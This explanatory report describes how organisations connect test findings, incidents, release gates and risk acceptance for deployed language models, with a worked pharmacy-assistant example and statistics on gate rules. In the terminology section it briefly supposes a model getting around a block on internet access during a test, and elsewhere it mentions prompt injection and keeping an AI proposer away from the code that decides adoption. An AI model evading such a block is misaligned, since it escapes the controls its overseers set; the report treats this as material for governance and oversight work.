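# Governing deployed language models: how test findings, incidents and release decisions are connected

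## Findings, incidents, release gates and accepted risk

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Organisations run such models inside chat assistants, programming tools and systems that act on a user's behalf. They learn about faults in these systems from tests before release, monitoring of live use, and incidents. What they learn should inform how they respond to an incident, whether they release a version, and whether they accept the remaining risk. Governing a deployed model largely means connecting what they learn to these decisions, by settling who hears of a fault, who can stop a release because of it, and what the organisation writes down.

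Two parties usually share the work. The provider supplies the model, and the deployer uses it in a product or service. One company can be both. For example, Anthropic provides the Claude models and also runs Claude Code, a programming tool that uses them.

### The parts of a deployed system

An imaginary pharmacy chain offers its customers a chat assistant. A system prompt, a block of standing instructions, precedes every conversation. A search step fetches documents, such as medicine leaflets, and adds them to the text the model receives. Tools let the model do things outside the conversation, like looking up an order. Filters check incoming questions and outgoing answers, and monitoring collects logs, alerts and complaints. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*, call such an arrangement a compound system and argue that tests of the model alone can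 miss flawed reasoning, wrong use of tools and unintended side effects. One answer may also involve several model calls. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for businesses, lists calls for checking safety, classifying what the user wants, rewriting the query, writing the answer and formatting it.

A change to any of these parts can alter what users get even if the model stays the same. A revised leaflet can change an answer, and a stricter filter can block a question that used to go through. Changes to monitoring can also affect users if an alert can end a conversation or hand it to a person.

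Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three examples from March and April 2026. To cut delays, the company lowered the model's default amount of reasoning before answering, and users found the tool less intelligent. It then shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, so the model kept losing track of why it had done things. Finally, it added a line to the system prompt limiting answer length. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them for both the new model and its predecessor. Anthropic reversed or fixed all three changes. This is the developer's own account, and it concerns code quality, not safety.

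Safety faults can reach users in the same way. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, three times in 2025. Two of the incidents were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

### The basic terms

The pharmacy assistant can supply an example for each term.

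| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation finding | A recorded result of a test or of monitoring that says something about how safely a model behaves | In 4 of 200 test conversations the assistant gives an adult dose for a child |
| Incident | An event in which a model's behaviour or use causes harm or breaks a safety rule | A parent follows such an answer and the child falls ill |
| Near miss | An event that could have caused harm but did not | A pharmacist notices the wrong dose before the parent leaves the shop |
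| Release gate | A point at which a version may go forward only if it meets stated conditions or a named person grants an exception | A version with any dosing error in the test set stays back unless the chief pharmacist signs an exception |
| Canary release | Giving a new version to a small share of users first and comparing it with the old one | Customers of two shops get the new version for a week |
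| Rollback | Replacing a released version with an earlier one | The chain restores last month's system prompt |
| Regression test | A test kept in the suite to show whether a fault once fixed has returned | The parent's question, in ten wordings, runs against every later version |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains after safeguards are in place | The assistant may still confuse two drugs when a customer misspells a name |
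| Risk acceptance | A decision by a person with authority to go ahead despite a stated residual risk | The chief pharmacist approves the launch with that risk on file until March |
| Risk owner | The named person who answers for a risk and may accept it | The chief pharmacist |

Other bodies define some of these terms differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, limits "AI incident" to events that lead to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights and legal obligations, property, communities or the environment. It classes near misses as "AI hazards", along with anything else that could plausibly lead to an incident. Suppose a model gets around a block on internet access during a test but causes no harm. This is an incident in the wider sense of the table because the model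 broke a safety rule, but under the paper's definitions it is at most a hazard. Anyone who compares incident counts from two organisations has to check which definition each one uses.

The nearest official counterpart to the risk owner is the *authorizing official* in US government information security. The glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines this as someone with authority to formally assume responsibility for running a system at an acceptable level of risk. The same glossary lists accepting a risk as a *risk response*, alongside avoiding, mitigating, sharing and transferring it. Acceptance is therefore something a person does, and a team that ships a known fault and tells nobody has not accepted the risk in this sense.

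### From test to test

Testing, release and incident response form a loop. The operator tests a version, and someone with authority compares the results with the gate's conditions and decides whether to release it. If they approve, the operator releases the version, preferably to a canary group first, and monitors it. When something goes wrong, staff assign the incident a severity level, which determines who handles it and how quickly, and contain it, often by rolling back the release. They then correct the cause, add a regression test for it, and test again.

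*A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an incident that led to a new release check. On 25 August 2025, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to some of its servers, after which Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The company's usual checks, which it describes as benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and canary groups, had not caught the fault. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September and added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Its public status page, *Model output quality* (2025), records the response moving from "investigating" to "monitoring" on 12 September and to "resolved" on 17 September, and links to the postmortem.

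Testing again has to cover more than the latest fault. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen regression suite that includes failures already seen, and reruns it whenever the model, the prompt templates, the ranking of search results or a large part of the document collection changes. The wording of an answer may differ from last time. What matters is whether the new configuration breaks a constraint, for instance by refusing less reliably or leaking personal data. *RADE* (2026) adds a fresh set of unfamiliar requests and a simple measure of change between versions:

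D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here g is the type of outcome that a version chooses for a request x, such as answering, abstaining or passing the case to a person. D is the share of requests on which two successive versions choose different types of outcome. A high value shows reviewers which requests to look at, but it doesn't prove a fault, since the update may be an improvement. D misses cases where both versions answer and only the second answer is wrong.

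### Where the loop breaks

The link between findings and decisions can break at the start, when a finding reaches nobody with authority to act. In August 2025 Anthropic knew that complaints online were increasing but had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes. On 29 August it changed how it spread traffic across servers, which made an existing routing fault much worse. The share of requests to one model sent to the wrong servers rose from 0.8% at first to 16% in the worst hour. Complaints jumped the same day, but the company did not immediately connect them to the traffic change. Better detection would have solved only part of this. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) states that "detection alone is not governance". Somebody still has to decide which changes matter, how much deviation is tolerable and what happens beyond that point.

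A second break occurs when a team repairs the fault behind an incident but adds no test for it. The test suite still can't detect the fault, and a later change can bring it back. The 2025 postmortem illustrates the danger. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for a bug that sometimes dropped the most probable next word. Engineers removed the workaround the following August, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper bug that it had been hiding. A regression test is the natural safeguard against such a removal, though a simple one might well have missed this bug, which appeared only under certain server conditions. Xia and colleagues want test cases, failures and corrective actions recorded together so that staff can revisit them.

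Someone may also let a version through a gate without recording the decision, as when a manager agrees in a chat message that one failed test can wait. If harm follows, investigators cannot tell whether the organisation knew of the fault and tolerated it or never noticed it, and nobody has a deadline for fixing it. A waiver is a recorded, time-limited permission to pass a gate with a condition unmet. It is meant to prevent these problems, and several proposals set out formats for it.

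The last break happens slowly, when someone accepts a risk on good evidence and nobody looks at it again as the system changes. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) argues that a fairness audit result describes one model on one date and does not show when it has stopped being true. New York City nevertheless treats a bias audit of a hiring tool as valid evidence for up to a year. Facchini would have a change to the model trigger a new audit, and the same reasoning applies to accepted risks. If the chief pharmacist accepted a risk because a filter was in place, a change to the filter should reopen the decision, whatever the date on the form.

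### Why ordinary software practice needs adapting

Regression tests, gates, canaries and rollbacks come from conventional software engineering, where the same input normally gives the same output, a specification defines what is correct, and a team chooses when to adopt a new version of a component. None of these conditions holds reliably for a hosted language model.

Outputs vary partly by design. The model assigns a score zᵢ to every possible next token (a word or piece of one), and the system draws a token at random with probability

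P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T, the temperature, controls how often less likely tokens come up. Setting T near zero removes most of this randomness, but the scores themselves also fluctuate. Chauvin and colleagues explain that a server processes many users' requests in one batch, that the other requests in the batch affect the calculation, and that successive requests may land on different processors. An earlier study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts, found that the same version disagreed with itself on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. So one failed test may be bad luck, and one pass may be good luck. *CASPER* (2026) follows an argument by Ma and colleagues that testers should judge "slices", groups of related test cases, instead of single cases or one overall score. How many repeats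 a gate then needs is a statistical question.

The missing specification is harder to work around. In test-driven development, a programmer writes a test for the required behaviour and then writes code until the test passes. Nobody can write out every acceptable reply to a worried parent, and the provider publishes no specification precise enough for a deployer to test against. Chishti and colleagues conclude that deployers must write their own, as measurable rules for each area of risk. For a code-writing assistant, they suggest a pass rate above 95% on database code, full compliance with the output format and no security violations. They tried the idea on seven Claude models with 25 prompts. Results for database and login code held steady but those for structured output drifted, which an average would have hidden. They acknowledge that the trial was small and manual, and that they set the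 thresholds by intuition. Release gates can also cover how a system runs, as well as what it answers. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) combined content scores with signals such as response time for one application with several cooperating models, and found that evidence coverage was the best sign of a severe regression.

Providers can change a hosted model while a deployer is using it. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 model endpoints, the addresses through which software calls a model, and compared the probabilities returned. They flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, none of them among OpenAI's 19. Their method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and no provider confirmed a change. They had asked four providers about earlier suspicions, but two did not reply and two declined to give details.

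In September 2025 and again a year later, Facchini gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1, under the same dated name, the same prompts asking how much to invest in a startup. The founder's name and university varied between prompts. The overall pattern across nine measured biases differed between the two dates (p = 0.005). The advantage for founders from elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, but neither that change nor any other individual change passed the strictest test. The study is therefore decent evidence that the model's biases changed, but only weak evidence of which ones.

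The share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, but this is poor evidence of silent change. Chishti and colleagues report that the drop happened "without any version change", whereas Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study behind the figures compared explicitly different versions. The drop is still a reason for caution when upgrading.

Even documented model changes cause problems. Facchini reports that on 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash while keeping the old name in service, and found no contract among six providers and hosts that guarantees a stable model. This weakens rollback in particular, because a deployer can restore its own system prompt but not a model that the provider has retired. *AI Assurance* concludes that a move to another model should be treated as a full release.

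### What different kinds of evidence can show

Proposed designs show how roles, tests and records could fit together, but a trial is needed to establish whether an organisation can maintain them under pressure. Statistics and experiments on release gates can show how often a gate would let a faulty version through, provided the test cases resemble real use.

Incident plans and developers' published rules are useful evidence of what an organisation has undertaken to do, but they don't show whether it did so. Facchini could compare promised with actual notice of a model's retirement in two cases, one at OpenAI and one at the French developer Mistral. Both companies' policies promised six months' notice, but both gave three, though OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. Laws likewise establish duties and deadlines but don't show whether organisations comply.

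Case reports come closest to showing how a decision or a failure unfolded. Many are developers' accounts of their own work, like Anthropic's two postmortems, and contain details that only an insider could supply and few outsiders can check. Outside reviewers can test these accounts only as far as the developer gives them access. Surveys cover more organisations but rely on what respondents report about their own practice.

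## Proposed designs for roles and records

### From test results to changes

Xia and colleagues have published the most detailed process for acting on test results. They write about agents, which are systems in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools. They first reviewed 134 academic sources and 27 tools, frameworks and platforms. Only 39 of the academic sources used test results to improve the system under test, compared with 22 of the 27 tools, frameworks and platforms. Academic papers are often written to compare models, which partly explains the gap, but research still offers few worked examples of what to do with a bad result.

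Their process has four steps. A team begins with an evaluation plan based on users' needs, legal and policy requirements, and the structure of the system. It ranks scenarios by the severity of a failure, the sensitivity of the field and how much risk those involved will tolerate. Since risk is hard to quantify early on, the team works forwards from events that might lead to harm, and backwards from a harm to the failure rate it could tolerate in a single kind of test. The pharmacy chain might start with a case where the assistant tells a customer having a stroke to rest, and ask how often the assistant may miss such a message.

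In the second step, the team writes test cases, drawing on public benchmarks, experts and documents from the field, and logs of earlier failures. It adds artificial cases for events too rare to appear in the logs. In the third step, it tests the system before release and keeps testing it in live use. It checks intermediate outputs, such as the documents the system's search returned, because a final score doesn't show where an error began. Automated graders can do much of this and pass ambiguous or high-risk cases to people. In the last step, the team changes the system, either by making small adjustments while it runs or by rebuilding parts of it. It also updates the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

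The process comes with a reference architecture, a general plan of the parts such a system needs. Its supply chain layer covers the work before release and keeps test cases, safety cases and results in one repository. The agent layer is the running system with its memory, tools and guardrails (rules and filters that block unsafe behaviour). The operation layer collects logs and evaluations and passes the findings to the people and software that make changes.

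Xia and colleagues tried the process on an assistant for Australian tax professionals. Tax experts and representatives of the tax office helped write test cases, and the tests exposed redundant searches and irrelevant citations, which the team corrected. The team was involved mostly before launch, so it tried the live-use steps only in a simulated environment, and it reports no figures for the improvement. Under the process, results lead to changes in the system, but nobody is assigned to decide whether a version may be released or to accept the remaining risk. Run-time adjustments widen this gap, because an agent that alters its own prompts or tools between releases is no longer the version the team tested.

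Kang and Wang (2026), in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, add a release decision to this process. In their design, a registry lists every version of each agent with one of five statuses: draft, approved, published, deprecated or retired. A draft becomes approved when its scores pass fixed thresholds, including at least 0.90 for correctness and no more than 5% harmful answers. Before it is published, which makes it available to other software, it must keep meeting those thresholds over several test cycles and a person must sign off. A published agent that goes too long without a test is tested automatically and loses its status if it fails.

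Kang and Wang built a small trial on Amazon's cloud platform, with six agents that answered personnel and compliance questions from mock data. Agents that used Amazon's Nova Pro model scored 0.73 for helpfulness on single questions but only 0.22 in longer conversations, and Kang and Wang held them back at the gate before publication. The results table lists one of these agents as passing the first check, although it scored 0.80 for correctness and the threshold was 0.90.

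Under this design's formal rules, an agent can change status only if the evidence meets the conditions for the new status. This prevents releases based on trust alone, but it also leaves no place to record a waiver or a decision to accept a risk. A manager who urgently needs to release an imperfect fix would have to lower the threshold or bypass the registry.

*GAF-Guard* (Tirupathi, Salwala and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM prototype that links risks to monitoring. A user describes what the system is for, a language model fills in a questionnaire and lists the likely risks, and the user corrects the list. Software then monitors live conversations for those risks and for requests outside the system's purpose, and reports any it detects. The best monitor for off-topic requests correctly classified 86% of artificial prompts about software development. The step from risk list to live monitoring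 is automatic, but the prototype has no step for deciding whether the system should go live.

### Who answers, and through which document

In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) review 122 studies and define accountability as a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator or a court, that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. They sort the actors around a language model into four groups and match these groups to the artefacts, or documents, that a forum can use to hold them to account.

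Providers account for their work through model cards (published descriptions of a model and its limits), evaluation reports and risk disclosures. Integrators, who build the search step, prompts and tools around the model, do so through application logs and written reasons for their design. Deployers use policies, lists of who holds which role, and audit trails. Overseers are internal reviewers and outside regulators. A professional who checks the model's output accounts for that work through review records and sign-offs, while a regulator mostly uses audits and sanctions to hold others accountable.

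The framework sorts these documents into four layers by their distance from the model: provenance, application logic, human oversight, and governance and redress. Chaturvedi and colleagues trace a doctor's question about blood-thinning drugs through the four layers. The first identifies the model and version, and the second ties each claim to a medical guideline. In the third, a named clinician deletes an unsupported sentence and records why. The fourth logs that correction, and a later audit of recurring problems leads to a documented change in the configuration. The records therefore link findings to repairs and, where a patient has been harmed, to redress.

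A deployer such as the pharmacy chain can change models or invoke its contract, but it cannot order the provider to repair anything. The framework assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it. Checking each of the chain's 2 million monthly conversations for one minute would take about 33,000 hours a month. Chaturvedi and colleagues leave systems that act without such review to future research, and they describe their framework as an unvalidated synthesis of the literature. The framework's main artefacts include audits and incident response, but not release decisions or risk acceptance.

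*Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) proposes that a deployer that cannot inspect the model or the company behind it should focus on testing its own application. The deployer first tests the model as a black box, without inspecting its internals or considering its intended use, and grades each fault for severity. A dangerous answer to an ordinary question ranks above one that takes deliberate manipulation to produce, since it can reach users who did nothing unusual. The deployer then runs "grey-box" tests, which use what it knows about its customers, rules and documents to estimate the risk each fault poses in that setting. For example, a failure to recognise an emergency would score badly at both stages.

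Pinacho-Davidson also proposes that the system produce a digitally signed report for every relevant answer, with the sources, components and decisions behind it. The signature can show that nobody altered the report later, but it can't show that the explanation is correct. Pinacho-Davidson argues for this design but did not trial it. It would give a deployer well-documented findings, but it does not cover how the deployer then decides on a release, handles an incident or accepts a risk.

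### Seven roles

*Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), an operating model from the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office, sets out a fuller allocation of roles for the public sector. A service passes through pilot, managed beta, beta and live phases. At each gate the team must produce specified evidence, and the outcome goes into a decision log. The options at the last gate are to go live, go live in a limited way, delay or reassess. A responsibility matrix shows who is accountable for each area of work, who does the work, and whom they must consult or inform. The model also includes a template for incident reports and requires the most serious incidents to be reported to three named offices or boards within 24 hours.

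CDDO forbids silent updates, so every change to a model must be recorded in the registry and the decision log. If a supplier changes the model, the default is to pause the service until the team has tested it again. CDDO published the operating model as a reference version in May 2026 and reports no trial of it. None of its eight templates is for accepting a risk. A department needs approval from the AI Governance Board to go below the standard accuracy levels, but the operating model prescribes no record for the exception.

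No single design contains all the roles that the three decisions need. The table combines them, with the pharmacy chain's holders in brackets.

| Role | Task | Power over a release | Counterpart in CDDO's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator (test lead) | Designs and runs tests, writes findings | Can recommend a halt | Principal technologist, accountable for the evaluation plan |
| Product owner (head of the assistant) | Runs the service, proposes new versions, repairs faults | Can propose a release and can halt | Service or product owner |
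| Incident lead (pharmacist on call) | Grades and contains incidents, writes the incident record | Can halt but not restart | On-call staff do the work; the service or product owner is accountable |
| Release authority (digital director) | Compares findings with the gate's conditions and decides | Can release, refuse and restart | Senior responsible owner |
| Risk owner (chief pharmacist) | Accepts or rejects a stated residual risk | Must sign before a version with an unmet condition goes out | No separate role; the senior responsible owner answers for the service |
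| Independent reviewer (clinician outside the team) | Checks the findings and the reasons for a decision | Can take an objection to the board | Independent assurance and external audit for the highest-risk services |
| Board | Sets how much risk the organisation will bear, settles disputes | Can overrule a decision, with written reasons | AI Governance Board |

A small company will not have seven people for these roles, but it can merge several of them. The product owner should not also be the release authority, because the person who promised the new version would then judge whether it is ready. CDDO's matrix comes close to a similar conflict because it makes the service or product owner accountable for incidents in their own service.

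### Why one person may release and another may halt

It makes sense to give one person the power to release a new version of an assistant and several people the power to halt it. A release can usually wait a day while someone weighs the evidence, but a halt often cannot, and the first person to see the harm may be a pharmacist on a night shift who has no part in planning releases. A mistaken halt also does less harm than a mistaken release, which may injure someone, as long as customers can use an earlier version or turn to human staff in the meantime. Without either, a halt takes away help that some customers need.

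Kang and Wang's registry has a version of this asymmetry, since a person must sign before an agent goes live but an alarm alone can demote it. But demotion is only a weak halt. In the case they simulated, a demoted agent would have had a 30-day grace period before retirement. Only a critical failure, such as a data breach, sends an agent directly back to draft.

Alzahrani (2026), in *Conservative Meta-Agent Search*, builds the separation into software. In a simulated investment system, a language model proposes changes to a team of agents, while fixed code that the model cannot edit determines which changes to adopt and when to reverse them. With that code held constant, the rate of unjustified promotions stayed between 3.2% and 3.5% for both stronger and weaker proposers, although the quality of the proposals affected the system's performance. This is only modest support for separating the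 adoption decision from the proposer, because Alzahrani designed the simulator and did not test the system in live use.

Banks offer an older precedent. They use models to estimate, for example, which borrowers will default, and a faulty model can cost them money. In 2011 US supervisors issued guidance on this risk. The guidance, known as SR 11-7, called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people independent of the model's builders. According to RiskTemplate (2026), a vendor's site, insurers, asset managers and financial technology firms based their own rules on SR 11-7.

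The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 and mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The earlier principle seems to have survived, since a summary in RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists clear accountability and effective independent challenge among the main points. But the new text explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, according to the consultancy Patomak's note *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It is also not binding. One of the issuing agencies states that it "does not set forth enforceable standards", as quoted in Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). The agencies plan to ask for information about generative and agentic systems,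 according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

For language models, the bank guidance is an analogy and imposes no duty. It is a better precedent for independent review than for a separate power to halt a model, and a reviewer can challenge a model thoroughly without having any means of stopping it.

Critics can fairly object that separation slows decisions. Kang and Wang concede that human sign-off adds delay, and suggest a faster route for low-risk changes such as prompt edits. Prompt edits are a poor example of low-risk changes, as the line added to Claude Code's system prompt showed. CDDO instead lets teams deploy certain pre-approved kinds of service in its two lower risk tiers without board review. This saves time where little can go wrong and keeps board review for services like the pharmacy's.

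The other objection is that separation blurs responsibility, as CDDO's own text illustrates. In its description of the boards, a departmental assurance board "approves go-live", but in the responsibility matrix, the senior responsible owner is accountable for that decision and the board is only consulted. If a service then harmed someone, the owner and the board could each blame the other. Chaturvedi and colleagues treat this diffusion of responsibility as a central way accountability fails.

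The problem in CDDO's text is that it gives one decision to two holders. Releasing and halting are separate decisions, and each can have clear rules about who may make it. Restarting is difficult when the product owner wants the service back and the incident lead does not. If only the release authority can restart a version, and must write a new release decision to do so, it remains clear who chose to go ahead. The case for separating the risk owner from the release authority is weaker. The separation makes sense in the pharmacy because a digital director cannot judge a medical risk, but in a company without such a divide one person could do both jobs.

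### Four records and the identifiers that join them

Kang and Wang's sample registry entry lists the agent's model and version, latest scores, last test time, and links to the previous and next versions. It has no field for incidents or accepted risks. CDDO has a decision log and an incident report but no risk acceptance form. A full set needs four types of record, each numbered in its own series.

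| Record | Main fields | Identifiers of other records |
|---|---|---|
| Finding (F) | Version tested; test set and its edition; number of cases and failures; result for the live version; sample failures; severity; evaluator; date | Earlier findings on the same fault; the incident that prompted the test, if any |
| Incident (I) | Time and means of discovery; what happened and to whom; version live at the time; severity level; incident lead; containment; cause; regression test added | Release decision and risk acceptance for that version; related findings |
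| Release decision (D) | Candidate and the version it would replace; each gate condition and its result; decision and reasons; any waiver and its end date; canary plan; version for rollback; release authority | Findings considered; risk acceptance relied on; later incidents |
| Risk acceptance (A) | Residual risk in plain words; expected frequency; safeguards relied on; versions covered; risk owner; expiry date; events that reopen the decision | Findings used as evidence; release decisions that depend on it; later incidents |

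The version number links the four records. It has to identify the whole configuration, including the system prompt, document collection, tools and filters. If it identifies only the model, two different systems can share a number, and their records will appear to describe the same system.

The links also need to run in both directions. When an incident follows from a release decision, someone must add the incident's number to the decision. Otherwise a manager who later consults the decision as a guide to a similar case will not learn that it turned out badly. Such additions should leave the original wording unchanged, so that readers can still see what the signatory knew at the time.

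### One finding at the pharmacy chain

The chain's assistant handles 2 million conversations a month. About 10,000 of them, or one in 200, are emergencies in which it should advise urgent care. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about five emergencies, so the test lead keeps a separate set of 1,000 test emergencies. On 2 March she uses it to test version 42, the candidate, and version 41, which is live. Version 42 fails to advise urgent care in 4 cases and version 41 in 1.

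She records this as finding F-118 and attaches the failed conversations. She includes the raw counts because numbers this small can differ by chance. In three of the four failed conversations, the customer asked about a medicine and mentioned the dangerous symptom only in passing. If real emergencies resemble the test ones, version 42 would miss about 40 a month, compared with about 10 for version 41.

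Version 42 would pass the thresholds in two of the published designs. It handles 99.6% of the test emergencies correctly. CDDO asks for at least 95% task accuracy in its highest-risk tier, and Kang and Wang allow up to 5% harmful answers. The chain's gate is stricter because a new version must miss no more test emergencies than the live one. The product owner asks for a waiver because version 42 is much better at repeat prescriptions. The chief pharmacist will not accept the added risk, and on 4 March the digital director refuses the release in decision D-31, which cites F-118 and gives both their reasons.

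For version 43, the team adds a filter that looks for a list of dangerous symptoms and puts urgent-care advice at the top of the answer. The new version fails in 1 of the 1,000 test emergencies, which the test lead records as F-121 with a link to F-118. In A-12, the chief pharmacist accepts the remaining risk of about 10 missed emergencies a month, on condition that the filter uses symptom list 6. The acceptance expires on 30 June, and any change to the filter or the model reopens it. On 17 March the digital director approves version 43 in D-32, which cites F-121 and A-12, sets a canary release in two shops, and keeps version 41 ready for rollback. The canary release shows no problem, and all customers get version 43 a week later.

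On 9 April a woman writes that her father's speech has been slurred since he started new tablets. The assistant explains the tablets' side effects but does not tell her to seek urgent care. She calls an ambulance anyway, and her father recovers. The assistant has broken a safety rule, so this is an incident. The pharmacist on call opens incident record I-57, halts the live version and restores version 41. An earlier acceptance, A-9, covers version 41 until the end of May, so the rollback needs no new signature.

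The next morning the independent reviewer starts from I-57, where the logs show that version 43.1 was live. She finds no release decision for that version. D-32 covers version 43, and the two configurations differ only in that version 43.1 uses symptom list 7. An engineer had shortened the list on 2 April after customers complained of needless warnings, removing "slurred speech" among other phrases. He had not thought of this as a release. A-12 applies only to list 6, so the chief pharmacist had never accepted the risk of using list 7.

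The reviewer has to ask how a change reached customers without passing a gate. If the same failure had occurred in version 43 with list 6 in place, I-57 would have linked to D-32 and then to A-12, and the case would have been one of the 10 or so a month that the chief pharmacist had accepted in writing. The reviewer would then have had to ask whether that acceptance was right.

The test lead adds ten wordings of the woman's message to the regression tests and records version 43.1's failures on them as F-126. The chief pharmacist reopens A-12. Version 43 can return only if the digital director makes a new release decision. The chain also changes its deployment software to reject any configuration without the number of an approved release decision.

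## Release gates: rules, statistics and experiments

The pharmacy chain's software now rejects any version without an approved release decision. This protects customers only if the release gate usually stops bad versions and lets good ones through. How well the gate does this depends on the rule that turns test results into a decision and on how many tests the chain has run.

### From results to a decision

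Most gates have more than two outcomes. A version may go forward (promote), stay back while the team investigates (hold), or go to a named person who decides (review). Rollback normally means withdrawing a live version, but some writers also use the word for rejecting a version that never left the test environment.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* describes a release gate with five thresholds for a marketing assistant. The assistant must complete at least 80% of tasks, keep track of the context in at least 90% of longer research conversations, give 95% of its responses within 15 seconds, pass at least 95% of safety tests, and cite sources in at least 80% of the answers that need them. A build that meets all five goes forward. The gate rejects a build that falls below 70% of any target and holds one that misses by less. Using 70% throughout is convenient but too lenient on safety,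 where the line for rejection is a 66.5% pass rate, so the gate would hold rather than reject a build that failed a third of its safety tests.

Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, treat different kinds of failure differently. An IT consulting firm uses their gate to assess assistants that answer from retrieved documents. Each test case x produces results on several metrics, such as whether the answer used the right document. M(x) is the set of these results, and F(x) contains the ones that failed. The operator gives each metric m a mode μ(m), which is observe, review or block. A fixed list C holds critical failures that always block: missing documents, the wrong source or document version, forbidden phrases, personal data or secrets, prompt injection (text that tries to override the system's instructions), and output in the wrong format. The decision on a case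 is the first of these lines that applies:

- dec(x) = not evaluable, if M(x) = ∅
- dec(x) = block, if any m in F(x) has μ(m) = block or belongs to C
- dec(x) = manual review, if any m in F(x) has μ(m) = review
- dec(x) = promote, otherwise

A failed metric in observe mode appears in the results but does not affect the decision. List C overrides the modes, so nobody can disable the check for personal data by setting it to observe.

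One blocked case blocks the version. If no case is blocked, a person reviews the version when at least one case needs review or could not be evaluated by the gate. If the gate could not evaluate any of the cases, the run counts as not evaluable. The version goes forward automatically only if every case passes, so missing evidence never counts as a pass. When the grading software returns a malformed score, the case goes to a person instead of being left out of the average.

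This rule becomes harder to satisfy as the test set grows. Suppose the chain blocked release for any case of "fails to advise urgent care". One failure in 1,000 test emergencies would then stop a version, and version 43 and the live version 41 would both fail. A version that misses one emergency in 1,000 on average would pass only 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). For rare failures that no version avoids entirely, the chain needs to compare the candidate with the live version.

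Zeloni and colleagues add a statistical comparison for this purpose. If p_A is the true pass rate of the live version and p_B that of the candidate, the risk of a regression is

ρ = P(p_B < p_A − δ | data)

where δ is the smallest drop that matters in practice. The calculation begins by treating every pass rate as equally likely and then updates on the test results. By default, the comparison blocks a version if ρ is at least 0.8 and sends it to a person if ρ is at least 0.5.

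For the pharmacy, the gate's decision depends on δ. The default of 0.03 allows 300 more missed emergencies in a month with 10,000 emergencies. With that default and the chain's results of 4 failures against 1, ρ is practically zero and version 42 goes forward. With δ at 0.001, which allows 10 more missed emergencies a month, ρ is about 0.79 and a person has to decide. With δ at zero, ρ is about 0.89 and the gate blocks the version. Zeloni and colleagues say δ should be set for each client, and a deployer that keeps the default has in effect decided how much harm to ignore.

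An organisation will sometimes want to release a version that fails a condition. Liang (2026), in *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems*, proposes a gate that requires zero critical safety failures and a record of each decision, including any waiver, its approver and a note on the residual risk. Liang also wants written reasons for any change to a threshold, because "changing a gate can be as consequential as changing a model". Unlike a waiver for a single version, a lower threshold applies to every later version as well.

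### What 1,000 tests can show

Version 42 failed in 4 of 1,000 test emergencies, and version 41 failed in 1. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true failure rates reasonably compatible with the result, is about 0.11% to 1.02% for version 42 and 0.003% to 0.56% for version 41. In a month with 10,000 emergencies, version 42 might fail in 11 to 102 of them and version 41 in 0 to 56.

The intervals overlap widely, and comparing the versions directly is no more conclusive. If the versions were equally good, five failures would split 4 to 1 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 37% of the time. Since both versions faced the same emergencies, the chain can also compare them case by case, one of the methods Liang suggests. If version 42 also failed the one case that version 41 failed, the versions differ on only three cases, and version 42 did worse on all three. If the versions were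 equally good, all three would still favor the same version a quarter of the time.

The test therefore does not show that the versions differ, but the best estimates are still 40 missed emergencies a month for one version and 10 for the other. The digital director was right to refuse version 42, because a wrong refusal would only delay better handling of repeat prescriptions.

The chain would need roughly 4,350 test emergencies for each version to have a four-in-five chance of telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.1%.

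The chain's own condition, that a new version must miss no more test emergencies than the live one, also gives the wrong result fairly often. If both versions have a true miss rate of 0.1%, the chain will reject the new one about 35% of the time because it misses more by chance. If the new version's true miss rate is instead 0.4%, it will still pass about 12% of the time.

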